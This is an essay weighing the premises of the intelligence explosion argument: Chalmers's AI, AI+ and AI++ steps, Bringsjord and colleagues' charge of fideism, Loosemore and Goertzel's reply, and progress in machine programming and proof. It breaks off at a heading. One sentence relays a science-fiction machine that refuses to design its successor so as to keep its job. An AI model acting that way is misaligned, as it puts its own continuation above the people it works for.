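# Are the three premises of the intelligence explosion argument probable?

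## The three premises and what they claim

The intelligence explosion argument is about what would follow if people built machines as intelligent as themselves. Designing machines takes intelligence, so a machine more intelligent than its makers could design a better machine than they can. That machine could design a better one again, and before long the latest machines would be far more intelligent than any human. Many writers call this outcome the singularity.

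The statistician I. J. Good set out the basic reasoning in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The philosopher David Chalmers recast it as three premises and a conclusion in *The Singularity* (2010). Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello restated the premises in a chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Moor and colleagues, 2012) and judged that the three are not even probable. How strong a claim each premise makes depends on its definitions and time limits, which differ between the 2010 and 2012 versions.

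### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers and Bringsjord's group both quote this passage but stop just before the proviso. The omission does not affect the reasoning, because the proviso is about whether people can safely leave inventing to the machine, and an explosion could happen either way.

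In *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines*, Good (1951) had already placed the line between machines inferior to people and machines superior to them at roughly the point where a machine could do its own programming. Bringsjord and his co-authors looked to the same ability sixty years later.

The 1965 paper also includes a step leading to the ultraintelligent machine. On British television in 1962, B. V. Bowden had dismissed the idea of building a machine only as clever as a person, because people already have an easier way of producing human brains. Good agreed that a machine with ordinary human abilities would be uneconomical. But he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone able to build one could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money, though he gave no calculation for the factor of two. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build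 an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, which did not happen.

Good's explosion begins with a machine far more intelligent than people, but Chalmers's version of the argument needs only one that is somewhat more intelligent. Suppose people design such a machine. It will be better than people at designing machines, so it can design a machine more intelligent than any that people can design. Since people designed the first machine, it can design one more intelligent than itself. The same holds for its successor, and if every machine does what it is capable of, the result is a sequence of ever more intelligent machines.

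### Chalmers's version

Chalmers fixed three levels of machine intelligence:

- **AI** is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human.
- **AI+** is artificial intelligence more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- **AI++**, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

With these he stated the argument, which in slightly rearranged wording runs:

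1. Before long, absent defeaters, there will be AI.
2. If there is AI, then soon after, absent defeaters, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, then soon after, absent defeaters, there will be AI++.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers called the first premise the equivalence premise, the second the extension premise and the third the amplification premise. He argued for each separately and used Good's reasoning only for the third.

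The definitions assume that intelligence is a single quantity that can be compared between a person and a machine. Chalmers adopted this assumption for simplicity, but he also worked out a version without it. That version replaces intelligence with any ability that makes its possessor better at creating systems with the same ability, such as programming. For the main version, he also stipulated that only behaviour counts, so a system with superintelligent outputs is superintelligent whether or not it is conscious. He set the human standard at the level of present-day people, so a cleverer future population would not change the threshold for AI+. He counted people with computing implants in their brains as artificial, and as AI+ if they were intelligent enough.

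Greater speed alone does not count as greater intelligence. In an intelligence explosion, each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one. In a speed explosion, machines no more intelligent than people design faster processors and run on them, so they finish the next design sooner.

Chalmers traced the speed argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. If processor speed doubles after every two years of work as the designers experience time, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. Physical limits would stop the doublings at some point. A speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other, though they would reinforce each other. Chalmers used the word "singularity" for an intelligence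 explosion, with or without a speed explosion.

Other definitions are stronger than Chalmers's. Thorstad (2024), a critic, describes the singularity hypothesis as a prediction that growth will accelerate rapidly and end in a fundamental discontinuity in human history. Chalmers's four-line argument does not require acceleration, and would allow machines to take thirty years over the second step and thirty more over the third. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) require systems far more capable than humanity as a whole, whereas Chalmers compares machines with the single most intelligent person. Evidence against one of these hypotheses may therefore not count against another.

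### Time limits and defeaters

Chalmers defined "before long" as within centuries, "soon after" as within decades, and "before too long" as the sum of the three intervals. He chose these limits to be cautious, though he thought "within years" would not be unreasonable for the second and third steps. Others had predicted shorter timelines. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. The novelist Vernor Vinge, who introduced the term "singularity", predicted in 1993 that greater-than-human intelligence would come between 2005 and 2030. In 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021, and in 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2030.

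These are outer limits, so they would still be met if AI++ arrived next year. The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) mistook them for forecasts when he inferred that AI++ will not arrive within the lifetime of anyone now alive, unless people find ways to extend life dramatically.

A defeater, in Chalmers's sense, is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy or money. Others are motivational, as when people lose interest, decide that a singularity would be bad, or pass laws to stop the research. The machines might be unwilling too. Good knew of a science fiction story in which a machine refused to design a better one because it did not want to lose its job. He replied that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new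 equipment.

The definition of a defeater has to be narrow. If it covered anything that prevents a singularity, the conclusion would be the nearly trivial claim that AI++ will arrive unless something stops it. If governments ban the research and enforce the ban, researchers and machines still have a capacity they are not using, so the ban is a defeater, and all three premises can still be true. But if every gain in intelligence brings a smaller gain in the next generation, until progress stalls well short of AI++, then the capacity is missing and the third premise is false. Chalmers conceded that the line is blurry in places. One could class a shortage of resources as a bad circumstance or as a sign that the capacity was never there.

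Prinz pointed out that, because of this qualification, how likely AI++ is depends on how likely defeaters are. Someone who accepts all three of Chalmers's premises has accepted only that AI++ will come if no defeaters intervene.

### The restatement of 2012

Bringsjord and colleagues adopted the three-step structure but changed most of the rest. Each of their premises states what does the creating: human intelligence (HI) creates AI, AI creates AI+, and AI+ creates AI++.

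| | Chalmers | Bringsjord and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI | At least as intelligent as an average human | At the level of human persons |
| AI+ | More intelligent than the most intelligent human | Above the level of human persons |
| AI++ | As far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse | The superintelligence that makes up the singularity |
| Who creates AI+ | People or machines | AI |
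| Time limit | Centuries for AI, then decades for each later step | Less than a century for the whole |
| Defeaters | Set aside in every premise | Not mentioned |

Of these changes, naming the creators alters the second premise most. Chalmers's wording requires only that AI+ arrive soon after AI, and in defending it he wrote of *our* capacity to extend whatever method produced AI. Human engineers could therefore make his premise true by improving their own system, but that would not satisfy the 2012 wording, which requires the AI itself to build AI+.

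Bringsjord and colleagues set a limit of one century to keep the prediction within the foreseeable future. They found "centuries" too wide a range for that, and described a full century as more than charitable compared with the dates given by Good, Vinge, Yudkowsky and Kurzweil. They attached the limit to the conclusion but left the premises undated. Undated premises cannot yield a dated conclusion, so the limit has to apply to the premises too, and all three steps must fit within the same hundred years. Chalmers instead gives each step its own time limit.

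Without the exception for defeaters, the premises become unconditional predictions. A war that destroyed every computer laboratory in 2040 would falsify the later premises but not Chalmers's. A low probability for the 2012 version may therefore reflect fear of catastrophe as easily as doubt about machines.

The looser definitions have the opposite effect. "Above the level of human persons" doesn't specify which persons, so a machine only a little better than most people might qualify. Chalmers's definitions remove this ambiguity, and a reader can combine them with the 2012 account of what creates what. The second premise would then be that if there is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, such machines will create one more intelligent than the most intelligent human.

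### What follows from the premises

An argument is valid when its conclusion must be true if all its premises are. Without its qualifications, the intelligence explosion argument has a valid form: A; if A then B; if B then C; therefore C. Here A, B and C stand for the arrival of AI, AI+ and AI++. The argument stays valid with the qualifications as long as the conclusion includes them too, so Chalmers repeats "absent defeaters" in the conclusion and adds up the time limits. Bringsjord and colleagues reject the argument but agree that it is formally valid.

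Anyone who denies the conclusion must therefore deny at least one premise. Chalmers wanted to force that choice on his opponents, and he partly succeeded. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to 26 commentaries on the paper, he counted about seven wholehearted sceptics. Three of them, including Bringsjord, engaged with his arguments in detail.

However, denying a premise does not refute the conclusion, because AI++ might arise in a way that the premises leave out. People might build AI+ themselves, or, as Chalmers noted, a system well below the human level might be able to improve itself and progress from there. Bringsjord's group did not conclude from their verdict that the singularity will never happen.

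The premises have another consequence that matters to the dispute. Write L(M) for the level of intelligence of a machine or class of machines, and treat people, for the sake of argument, as machines made of carbon. Bringsjord and colleagues observed that the premises entail

L(HI) < L(AI+),

which one may call the intelligence gap. The derivation is short. By the first two premises there will be AI+. By definition AI+ is more intelligent than people. So there will be machines on the far side of the gap. The inequality itself is true by definition, and what the premises add is that something will exist to which it applies. The third premise plays no part, so a person who accepts the first two and thinks AI++ impossible is still committed to the gap.

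Under Chalmers's definitions, the second premise is also stronger than its wording suggests. AI is at least as intelligent as the average human, and AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, so the premise requires progress from average intelligence to beyond that of someone like Alan Turing. A machine with the abilities of a competent engineer counts as AI, and so does one that outdoes every researcher in the world but one. The 2012 wording allows this progress to come from any of these machines or a long succession of them, but the premise comes true only when one of them has produced a machine that surpasses every human.

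## The 2012 dispute over whether the premises are probable

Bringsjord and his co-authors called their chapter *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*. Fideism is a term from the philosophy of religion for believing on faith, without good evidence or argument. They listed the ways people who expect the singularity might support their belief and argued that only faith is left.

### A scale for belief

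The chapter opens with events that its authors call weighty, unseen and temporally removed. An event is weighty if learning that it was coming would lead rational people to change their beliefs and behaviour significantly. It is unseen if it involves beings that nobody has yet observed, and temporally removed if it lies beyond the recent past or the immediate future. Nobody today can settle by observation whether such an event has happened or will happen. The authors' model cases are the miracles of Christianity, such as the Resurrection. They put the singularity in the same class, but add that they do not mean it is supernatural.

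To grade such beliefs, the authors borrowed a nine-point scale from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. It runs from "certainly false" to "certain", with "counterbalanced" in the middle. The upper half matters most here:

| Grade | The authors' example or test |
|---|---|
| Certain | 1 = 1; "I exist" |
| Evident | A healthy, sober person sees a coffee cup on the desk |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | The standard for a murder conviction in the United States |
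| Probable | Better than even, but too weak to convict |
| Counterbalanced | A rational person would bet neither for nor against |

The scale ranks claims without assigning them numbers, but "counterbalanced" corresponds to a probability of about one half, and "probable" covers the range from just above one half up to the next grade.

The authors then defined three standards of belief. Rationalism requires a deductive argument in which every step is valid and every premise is at least probable. Empiricism requires ordinary sense perception of the being or event itself, and valid deduction may then extend what was perceived. Fideism is the view that one ought to believe despite little or no evidence. Every argument for a fideist's belief has at least one premise that is counterbalanced or worse.

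Strong rationalism, which the authors hold, requires premises to be certain, while moderate rationalism requires them to be evident and weak rationalism requires only that they be probable. The authors also accept a weakest-link principle, on which an argument is no stronger than its weakest step. So if even one premise is only as likely as not, a person who believes the conclusion is a fideist, however good the other premises are.

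This definition of fideism is broader than the one Selmer and Alexander Bringsjord started with. Their 2011 abstract defined it as believing with no evidence at all, or even against hard evidence. Someone who has a valid argument with two evident premises and a third at even odds has quite a lot of evidence, so the 2011 definition would not have covered that person, though the 2012 definition does.

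### The argument by elimination

The paper argues that a believer in the singularity is a rationalist, an empiricist or a fideist. The argument from the three premises meets neither the rationalist nor the empiricist standard, so the believer is a fideist. To show that it fails both standards, the paper works down Chisholm's scale and tests whether the premises reach each grade.

They argued against the top three grades with a single possibility. Human minds might process information in ways that no ordinary computer can, in which case ordinary computers might never match them. Because this possibility is consistent, the first premise is not certain, but almost no prediction is certain.

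The paper then argued that this possibility also stops the premises from being evident or beyond reasonable doubt, because nobody has ruled it out beyond reasonable doubt. But an alternative creates reasonable doubt only when there is some reason to take it seriously, and consistency alone is not enough. In the paper's own example, the person looking at the coffee cup might be hallucinating, yet the paper still grades the cup as evident. The paper therefore referred readers to its authors' earlier work on minds and computation.

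They also argued that if human-level AI were evidently on its way, there should be visible signs of it, and they saw none. They wrote that a sharp toddler "makes a mockery" of any machine that tries to converse. Their other example was automatic programming, one of the original goals of AI research, in which a machine is given a mathematical specification of a function from whole numbers to whole numbers and must produce a program that computes it. They said no machine in 2012 could do this even for the functions that teachers set in introductory courses.

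The same authors made this point more bluntly in a comment on another chapter of the book, *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. They called automatic programming "wholly and embarrassingly stalled" and said that the hard part of AI is finding the right programs, and that faster computers do not supply them.

Taken literally, the programming test is too hard, because it requires a machine that can handle an *arbitrary* function. Some specifications define a computable function in terms of an unsolved mathematical problem, for instance "1 if the conjecture is true and 0 if it is false". Writing the correct program then means solving the problem, which no novice can do either. A fair test would use the exercises that novices get. Vinge, in a comment printed after the chapter, thought that a machine competitive with people at such a task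 sounded feasible with the computers and software of 2012.

Even apart from these facts, the elimination has a gap, because the three standards do not cover every believer. By the authors' definition, a fideist has no argument with good premises, but the authors examined only one argument. Someone might expect superintelligence because of a long trend in what machines can do. A forecast from a trend is not a deduction, so it fails the rationalist standard even if every premise is evident. But someone who relies on that forecast is not a fideist by this definition, because none of its premises is counterbalanced or worse.

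### The case against "merely probable"

Once the higher grades are ruled out, a believer can still say that each premise is merely probable. The paper allowed this as "the last possible escape from fideism". Its authors had not seen such humility among people who announce the coming of superintelligent machines, but they noted a precedent in religion, where the philosopher Richard Swinburne argued only that God's existence is more probable than not.

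They replied that people look highly unlikely to produce human-level AI, and added that they saw no reason to think such AI could produce AI+ anyway. They pointed out that work on reasoning as a kind of computation began with Aristotle more than two thousand years ago, and that hardware now moves information so fast that the brain seems "as slow as a disoriented caterpillar" by comparison. Yet there was still no machine that could solve problems at the level of a mediocre novice, even in a field as formal as programming.

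They then conceded that "this isn't much of an argument" and offered one they considered more principled, that believers cannot say what the intelligence gap between people and AI+ consists of.

The concession is fair. Machines have since learned to program far better than novices, but the inference was already weak on the evidence of 2012. Its main difficulty is that the result depends on when one starts counting. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough way to see this. Suppose that each year brings the same unknown chance of success, and that at the outset every value of that chance is equally likely. After *n* years without success, the probability of success within the next *m* years is

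m / (n + m + 1).

Counting from Aristotle gives about 2,300 years of failure by 2012, and a probability of about 4% for the following hundred years. Counting from 1950, when Alan Turing proposed his test of machine intelligence, gives 62 years of failure and a probability of about 61%. The first figure supports the authors' verdict and the second contradicts it.

Neither figure is a serious forecast, but the later start is easier to defend. Nobody in the Middle Ages was trying to write a program that writes programs, or had a computer to run one on. The authors could answer that the missing ingredient is an idea, and that people could have looked for it with pen and paper at any time. Even if so, very few people were looking. A single year of modern research probably contains more attempts than many earlier centuries, so counting years overstates the number of failed attempts.

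The comparison with a novice also measures only how far machines had to go in 2012, not how fast they were improving. On a task that needs many abilities at once, performance can stay near zero until the last ability is in place.

Judging the speed depends in turn on which research one counts. Schmidhuber's prize-winning neural networks learned from examples to recognise handwriting and images. In their comment on Schmidhuber, Bringsjord and colleagues dismissed these networks as low-level computation with no bearing on what makes people special. They named IBM's question-answering system Watson as the greatest AI achievement of the new millennium. The systems that later learned to converse and program were neural networks.

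Slow progress also matters less when the prediction allows more time. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander had objected to Chalmers's argument, saying that existing AI suggests human-level AI is far off. Chalmers replied that this distance might cast doubt on predictions of human-level AI within years, and perhaps within decades, but that it casts little doubt on a prediction of "centuries".

The 2012 limit of one century for all three steps is harder to meet. Chalmers's own cautious timetable for copying a human brain in software would exceed it. He allowed until the end of this century to simulate the brain's cells and their connections, another century for the remaining structure, and a third century for a body and its surroundings.

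Slow progress up to 2012 was therefore a reason to doubt that human-level AI would arrive within a few years. It was a weak reason to think the odds of arrival within the next century were below even, and it came nowhere near showing that human-level AI was "highly unlikely". The passage contains no evidence about the second premise and no separate discussion of the third.

### Loosemore and Goertzel's opposite verdict

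Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, who both work on artificial general intelligence, argued the opposite in the same book. Their chapter, *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2012), developed from an essay they had put online in March 2011.

The two chapters overlap less than their titles suggest. Loosemore and Goertzel assumed that human-level AI exists and asked what would happen next, so they defended the second and third premises but not the first. They mentioned a survey of researchers at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence, in which most expected human-level AI by the middle of this century, but admitted that the sample was biased. One could consistently agree with Bringsjord's group that human-level AI is improbable and with Loosemore and Goertzel that an explosion would follow if it were built.

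Loosemore and Goertzel set a stricter requirement for the starting machine than Chalmers did for AI. They held that the explosion begins only when a machine can understand its own design and is qualified to do AI research. A machine that could work as a general household servant would not be enough, because it might be useless in a laboratory. For them, an explosion was any rise to between 100 and 1,000 times the human level, measured loosely by the rate of discovery. At the top of that range, a machine with a high-school knowledge of physics could arrive at the theory of relativity within a day. They set no firm deadline and would have counted even a rise that took a century.

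They then went through seven possible limits on the speed of an explosion, which the futurist Anders Sandberg had posted to an email list in January 2011.

| Possible limit | Loosemore and Goertzel's answer |
|---|---|
| Economic growth | Rival governments would spare no effort to be first, and AI projects would drive growth |
| Investment | Software, finance and defence would all pay for a working machine |
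| Slow experiments | More intelligence would find faster ways to experiment |
| Software complexity | The machine could leave its software alone and move to faster hardware |
| Hardware demands | Needing a supercomputer would slow the making of copies only at first |
| Bandwidth | Machines could divide up most research, and each could run much faster before its internal connections became a limit |
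| Light-speed delays | Signals in the brain are so slow that electronics leaves room for a thousandfold gain |

The answers on money are the most convincing. A machine that can do the work of a skilled researcher is worth a great deal, so its owners would have a strong reason to build more. The answer on experiments is more doubtful. Loosemore and Goertzel observed that laboratories complain about the cost and shortage of good scientists, and seldom about how long experiments take. They argued that it would be a strange coincidence if research had reached the limits of both its supply of scientists and its experimental speed at the same time, so the limit on experimental speed must be further off.

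This shows some room for improvement, but not room for a factor of a thousand. Suppose that thinking takes up nine-tenths of the time on a research project and waiting for experiments takes up the rest. If the thinking became a thousand times faster and the experiments took as long as before, the whole project would run slightly less than ten times as fast. To go further, the machines would have to speed up the experiments too.

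Loosemore and Goertzel expected them to do so, perhaps with cleverer experiments on a very small scale, but acknowledged that nobody can know this in advance. In *Book review* (2013), the blogger at Bayesian Investor called their chapter the most interesting in the volume but still expected slow experiments to be an important limit.

A forum post similarly objected that the 2011 essay covered software complexity too briefly, and pointed to the theory of which problems inherently require a lot of computation. If improving an intelligent program is one of those problems, a smarter machine may still need an enormous amount of computation for each further gain.

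Loosemore and Goertzel fell back on the argument that the machine could run faster, and they relied on speed again in their answers on bandwidth and light-speed delays. Under Chalmers's definitions, greater speed alone does not count as greater intelligence. A mouse's brain running a thousand times faster, for example, would still not do algebra. Three of their seven answers therefore support a speed explosion, which would change the world but would not make the second or third premise true as Chalmers stated them.

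The two also became more confident over the course of the chapter. Early on they warned that too many factors interact for any reliable conclusion, but by the end they thought the step from human-level AI to an explosion should not be "a subject of serious doubt". Answering seven objections does not justify that change, especially as Sandberg had said that many more could be added.

In a comment printed with the chapter, the futurist Peter Bishop questioned whether the machine would understand its own design. People do not understand how their own minds work, and they might build an intelligent machine without understanding how it works either. He gave the example of a neural network, which learns from data and has no readable program to explain its judgements. His objection is a good one against Loosemore and Goertzel, who called self-understanding an "absolute prerequisite", but it is weaker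 against the second premise itself. As Chalmers pointed out in his reply to Aleksander, methods such as machine learning and artificial evolution can produce intelligence without a complete theory of it, and a machine could use those methods as well as a person could.

Bishop also doubted the speed. If people created another intelligence, he wrote, it would be the only known case of an intelligent species doing so, and it would have taken them some 50,000 years. He concluded, "Development? Probably. Explosive development? Who knows?" The 50,000-year figure has the same flaw as counting from Aristotle, since nobody was trying for nearly all of that time. But his caution about the rate is reasonable, because Loosemore and Goertzel had argued mainly that particular obstacles would not stop an explosion and had not estimated how fast each generation of machines would improve on the last.

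### Bringsjord's later statements

The 2012 chapter left open whether the singularity would happen, but Bringsjord has since called it "a mathematical impossibility" in an interview for Mind Matters News' *What AI Machines Won't Be Able to Achieve* (2022). He argued that, according to the theory of computation, a machine at one level of computing power cannot create a machine at a higher level. He had already made this argument in a commentary on Chalmers's paper, and Chalmers had answered that a machine can become far more intelligent without moving to a higher level of computing power in that sense.

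If Bringsjord's proof worked, the conclusion of the intelligence explosion argument would fall to the bottom of Chisholm's scale, and the record of AI research would no longer matter. Yet in the interview Bringsjord also made a stronger version of the argument from slow progress. He recalled hearing about the singularity in his first AI class, in the early 1980s, and said the date "always keeps getting moved out". After so many failures, he argued, people should conclude by induction that there is a fundamental problem. He suggested encouraging believers to bet on their dates. He also called predictions based on computing speed a "hardware fetish", and asked whether anyone would rate Picasso above Rembrandt for working faster.

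He had also become more doubtful about machines' ability to converse. According to a footnote in the 2012 chapter, Bringsjord had "happily conceded" in a 1992 book that a machine would one day pass the Turing test. In the interview, he thought it might be provable that no computer can work out what a sentence means in any context whatever. If so, he thought, the test would be much harder to pass than Turing supposed.

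Some of his examples were specific enough to check. He said that no machine could take a single sentence and at once write a coherent 500-word story from it, except perhaps by plagiarism. He also gave machines "no chance" of working out, and explaining, how many more apples two people with three and five apples need for their total to equal the seventh prime number. The answer is nine, because the seventh prime is 17. Chatbots now do both tasks routinely. This weakens the induction, which relied on a "massive gap" between machines and people that would not close. It does not affect the impossibility argument, because the examples concerned what machines could do at the time.

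Bringsjord's other work on the subject includes a 2017 chapter with Alexander Bringsjord, "The Singularity Business", which the publication list of his laboratory, RAIR Lab (2022), describes in its subtitle as a step toward an economics for "an AI-Infused World". A longer statement has been in preparation for some time. Bringsjord's own web page, with a curriculum vitae dated May 2026, announces a forthcoming book called *Will AI Match (or Even Exceed?) Human Intelligence?*

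The computer scientist William Rapaport drafted the "Yes" side of what appears to be this debate under the title *Will AI Succeed?*, and Bringsjord was to argue "No". Rapaport argues that only a mathematical argument could prove that some part of thinking is beyond computers, and that no such argument has won general acceptance. He concludes that there is no logical reason to think AI won't eventually match human intelligence. That would answer a claim that such AI is impossible, but the first premise could still be improbable within a century.

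## Machine programming and proof since 2012

Bringsjord and colleagues doubted the first premise in large part because machines could not program as well as a mediocre novice. Machines now pass any fair version of that programming test. They have also proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations.

### The automatic programming test

Taken literally, the test requires a machine to read the specification of any function on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) and write a program that computes it, which no machine or person can do.

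Some functions have a clear specification but no program. If we number all the programs in some language, we can define h(n) as 1 if program n eventually stops when given n as its input, and 0 if it runs forever. If a program H computed h, someone could write a program D that runs H on its input and does the opposite, so that D runs forever when H returns 1 and stops when H returns 0. D also has a number, d. If D stops on input d, then h(d) is 1, so D runs forever on d. If D runs forever on d, then h(d) is 0, so D stops. Both cases are contradictory, so H cannot exist, and no human can write it, however powerful their mind.

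The test is still unfair if it is restricted to functions that have programs. For any program k, there is a function that returns 1 for every input if k stops on input k, and 0 for every input if it doesn't. One of two one-line programs computes this function, but the programmer has to know which. A method that always chose correctly would reveal whether any given program stops, and would therefore compute h. So no step-by-step method can pass even this restricted test. People could do better only if human minds exceed the limits of ordinary computers, as Bringsjord and colleagues thought possible.

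A fair version of the test gives the machine exercises suited to a novice programmer. Each exercise has a short specification and a solution that a beginner could reasonably find, and the machine's program has to return the right value for every input. The exercises should also be new to the machine, because retrieving a stored answer is not programming.

In his comment in the volume edited by Eden and colleagues, Vinge suggested that the software of 2012 could do this, but he named no system that did, so his reply was a guess rather than a counterexample.

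A computer can solve the smallest programming exercises by generating every possible program in order of length and trying each one on sample inputs. But the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. With 50 symbols to choose from, there are about 10¹⁷ strings of ten symbols, which would take about three years to try at a billion per second. There are about 10³⁴ strings of twenty symbols, and trying them all would take far longer than the age of the universe. Finding longer programs therefore requires some way of guessing which candidates are worth trying.

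### The record before language models

The same difficulty had slowed theorem proving, since a computer also has to find a proof among a vast number of possible strings of symbols. In 1956 Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw, proved 38 theorems from the opening chapters of *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on logic. Forty years passed before William McCune's program EQP settled the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s.

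In automatic programming, John Koza bred programs by random variation and selection. About twenty years of this work produced roughly twenty useful inventions. Most involved electronic circuits, which a computer can easily simulate to check whether a design works.

Even checking a known proof could take a decade. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*, twelve referees spent four years on the proof and said only that they were 99% sure it was correct. Hales then started a project to check every step by computer, which lasted from January 2003 to August 2014.

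Software was no easier to verify. Leonardo de Moura worked on the problem at Microsoft and created Lean, a programming language for writing and checking proofs. In an interview for Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, he said that proving a program had no bugs used to cost ten times as much as writing it, so it was worthwhile only in critical areas such as cryptography.

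Bringsjord and colleagues therefore had grounds for their low opinion of the field in 2012, and little had changed ten years later. When Steven Strogatz interviewed the mathematician Kevin Buzzard for Quanta Magazine's *Can Computers Be Mathematicians?* (2022), people used Lean to check human-written proofs. Strogatz asked whether such programs would ever create proofs themselves.

### How machines learned to program and prove

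Language models provided the missing way to guess. A language model is a neural network trained on a very large collection of writing, including programs and mathematical papers, to predict the next piece of text. Given a specification, it writes a program piece by piece and tends to continue it in ways that resemble the programs it was trained on. It can therefore produce a few plausible programs where a blind search would try trillions. Many are still wrong, so something has to pick out the right ones.

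In programming and mathematics, a computer can often check an answer by running a program on test inputs, comparing a numerical answer with the correct one, or verifying a formal proof. Such checks also make possible a second kind of training, called reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, the computer marks each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the network to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Nobody has to write out a solution for the model to imitate, so training can continue on problems that no person has solved.

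Google DeepMind's AlphaProof was an early success for this approach. Its developers translated about 80 million mathematical statements into Lean and used reinforcement learning to train the system to prove them (Dong-Ilbo, *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화*, 2025). When AlphaProof worked on a hard problem, it also generated millions of similar problems and learned from those. DeepMind's 2024 entry solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, including one that only five of the 609 contestants solved.

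The following year DeepMind tried Gemini Deep Think, a general reasoning model, which solved five of the six problems. The mathematician Sang-il Oum told the newspaper that AlphaProof was slow because it had to prove every fact that Lean's library lacked, while Deep Think could cite known theorems as a mathematician does.

Lean provides the strictest of these checks. A large outer layer translates what the author wrote into a minimal logical language. A small inner program, the kernel, then checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. The check is the same whether the author is a professor, a student or a language model. The kernel contains no neural network. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that programmers have written versions of it in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. Authors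 can build on Mathlib, a shared library of more than two million lines that covers most of undergraduate mathematics.

Language models became good at writing Lean quickly. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) recalls that in February 2026 it was hard to get a model to translate a research paper into Lean, and that the resulting code was very poor. Within a month, though, Taylor and a colleague had two of their joint papers in Lean. Taylor had taken only about ten hours of Lean classes.

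Buzzard had a five-year project to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. De Moura says that Buzzard laughed in April when someone asked whether AI would help, and that a few months later AI formalised the whole proof in 11 days. The proof was already known, so the AI translated it rather than discovering it. But the Kepler project also formalised a known proof, and it took more than eleven years.

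### From specification to checked program

A small exercise shows how the pieces fit together. For each natural number n, find the largest whole number whose square is at most n. For n = 10 the answer is 3, because 3² is 9 and 4² is 16. In symbols, the answer r has to satisfy

r² ≤ n < (r + 1)².

This specification states what the answer must be but not how to find it. A language model might propose the following program in Lean:

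```
def root : Nat → Nat
  | 0 => 0
  | n + 1 =>
    let r := root n
    if (r + 1) * (r + 1) ≤ n + 1 then r + 1 else r
```

For input 0 the program returns 0. For any other number it first finds the answer r for the number before, and moves up to r + 1 if the square of r + 1 is now small enough. To show that the program is right for every input, the model also has to prove a theorem:

```
theorem root_correct (n : Nat) :
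    root n * root n ≤ n ∧ n < (root n + 1) * (root n + 1)
```

The proof is by induction. For n = 0 the program returns 0, and 0 ≤ 0 < 1. Now suppose that the program is right for n, so that r² ≤ n < (r + 1)². There are two cases for n + 1:

- If (r + 1)² ≤ n + 1, the program returns r + 1. The first half of the theorem is then just the condition that the program tested. The second half holds because n + 1 is at most (r + 1)², which is less than (r + 2)².
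- If (r + 1)² > n + 1, the program returns r. The first half holds because r² ≤ n, and the second half is the condition for this case.

If the program is correct for n, it is correct for n + 1. By induction, it is therefore correct for every natural number. The model writes this argument in Lean, and Lean's kernel checks it.

Suppose the model's first draft had "<" where the program has "≤". The draft would return 0 for input 1 instead of 1. The theorem would then be false, Lean would reject any attempt to prove it, and the model could use the error message to correct the program. Language models now routinely do exercises like this.

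However, the check proves only what the theorem states. If the theorem omitted its second half, a program that always returned 0 would pass. Buzzard gives a similar example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. A two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem looks right but is false, because its author forgot that the natural numbers in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

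Buzzard therefore recommends asking four questions about any AI-generated proof in Lean: whether the formal statement matches the theorem that the author announced, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly the formal statement, and whether the proof exploits a flaw in Lean itself. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

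### Results by December 2026

Both novice exercises and much harder tests are now too easy to measure progress. Epoch AI, a research institute, runs a mathematics benchmark called FrontierMath, whose Tier 4 contains research-level problems. When Epoch introduced Tier 4 in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

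Models have progressed just as quickly on open mathematical problems. In late 2025, it was news when a model solved even one unaided. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* reports the mathematician Johannes Schmitt's claim that GPT-5 had done so. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* describes how, by July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about when a function built from polynomials has an inverse of the same kind.

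#### The Riemann hypothesis

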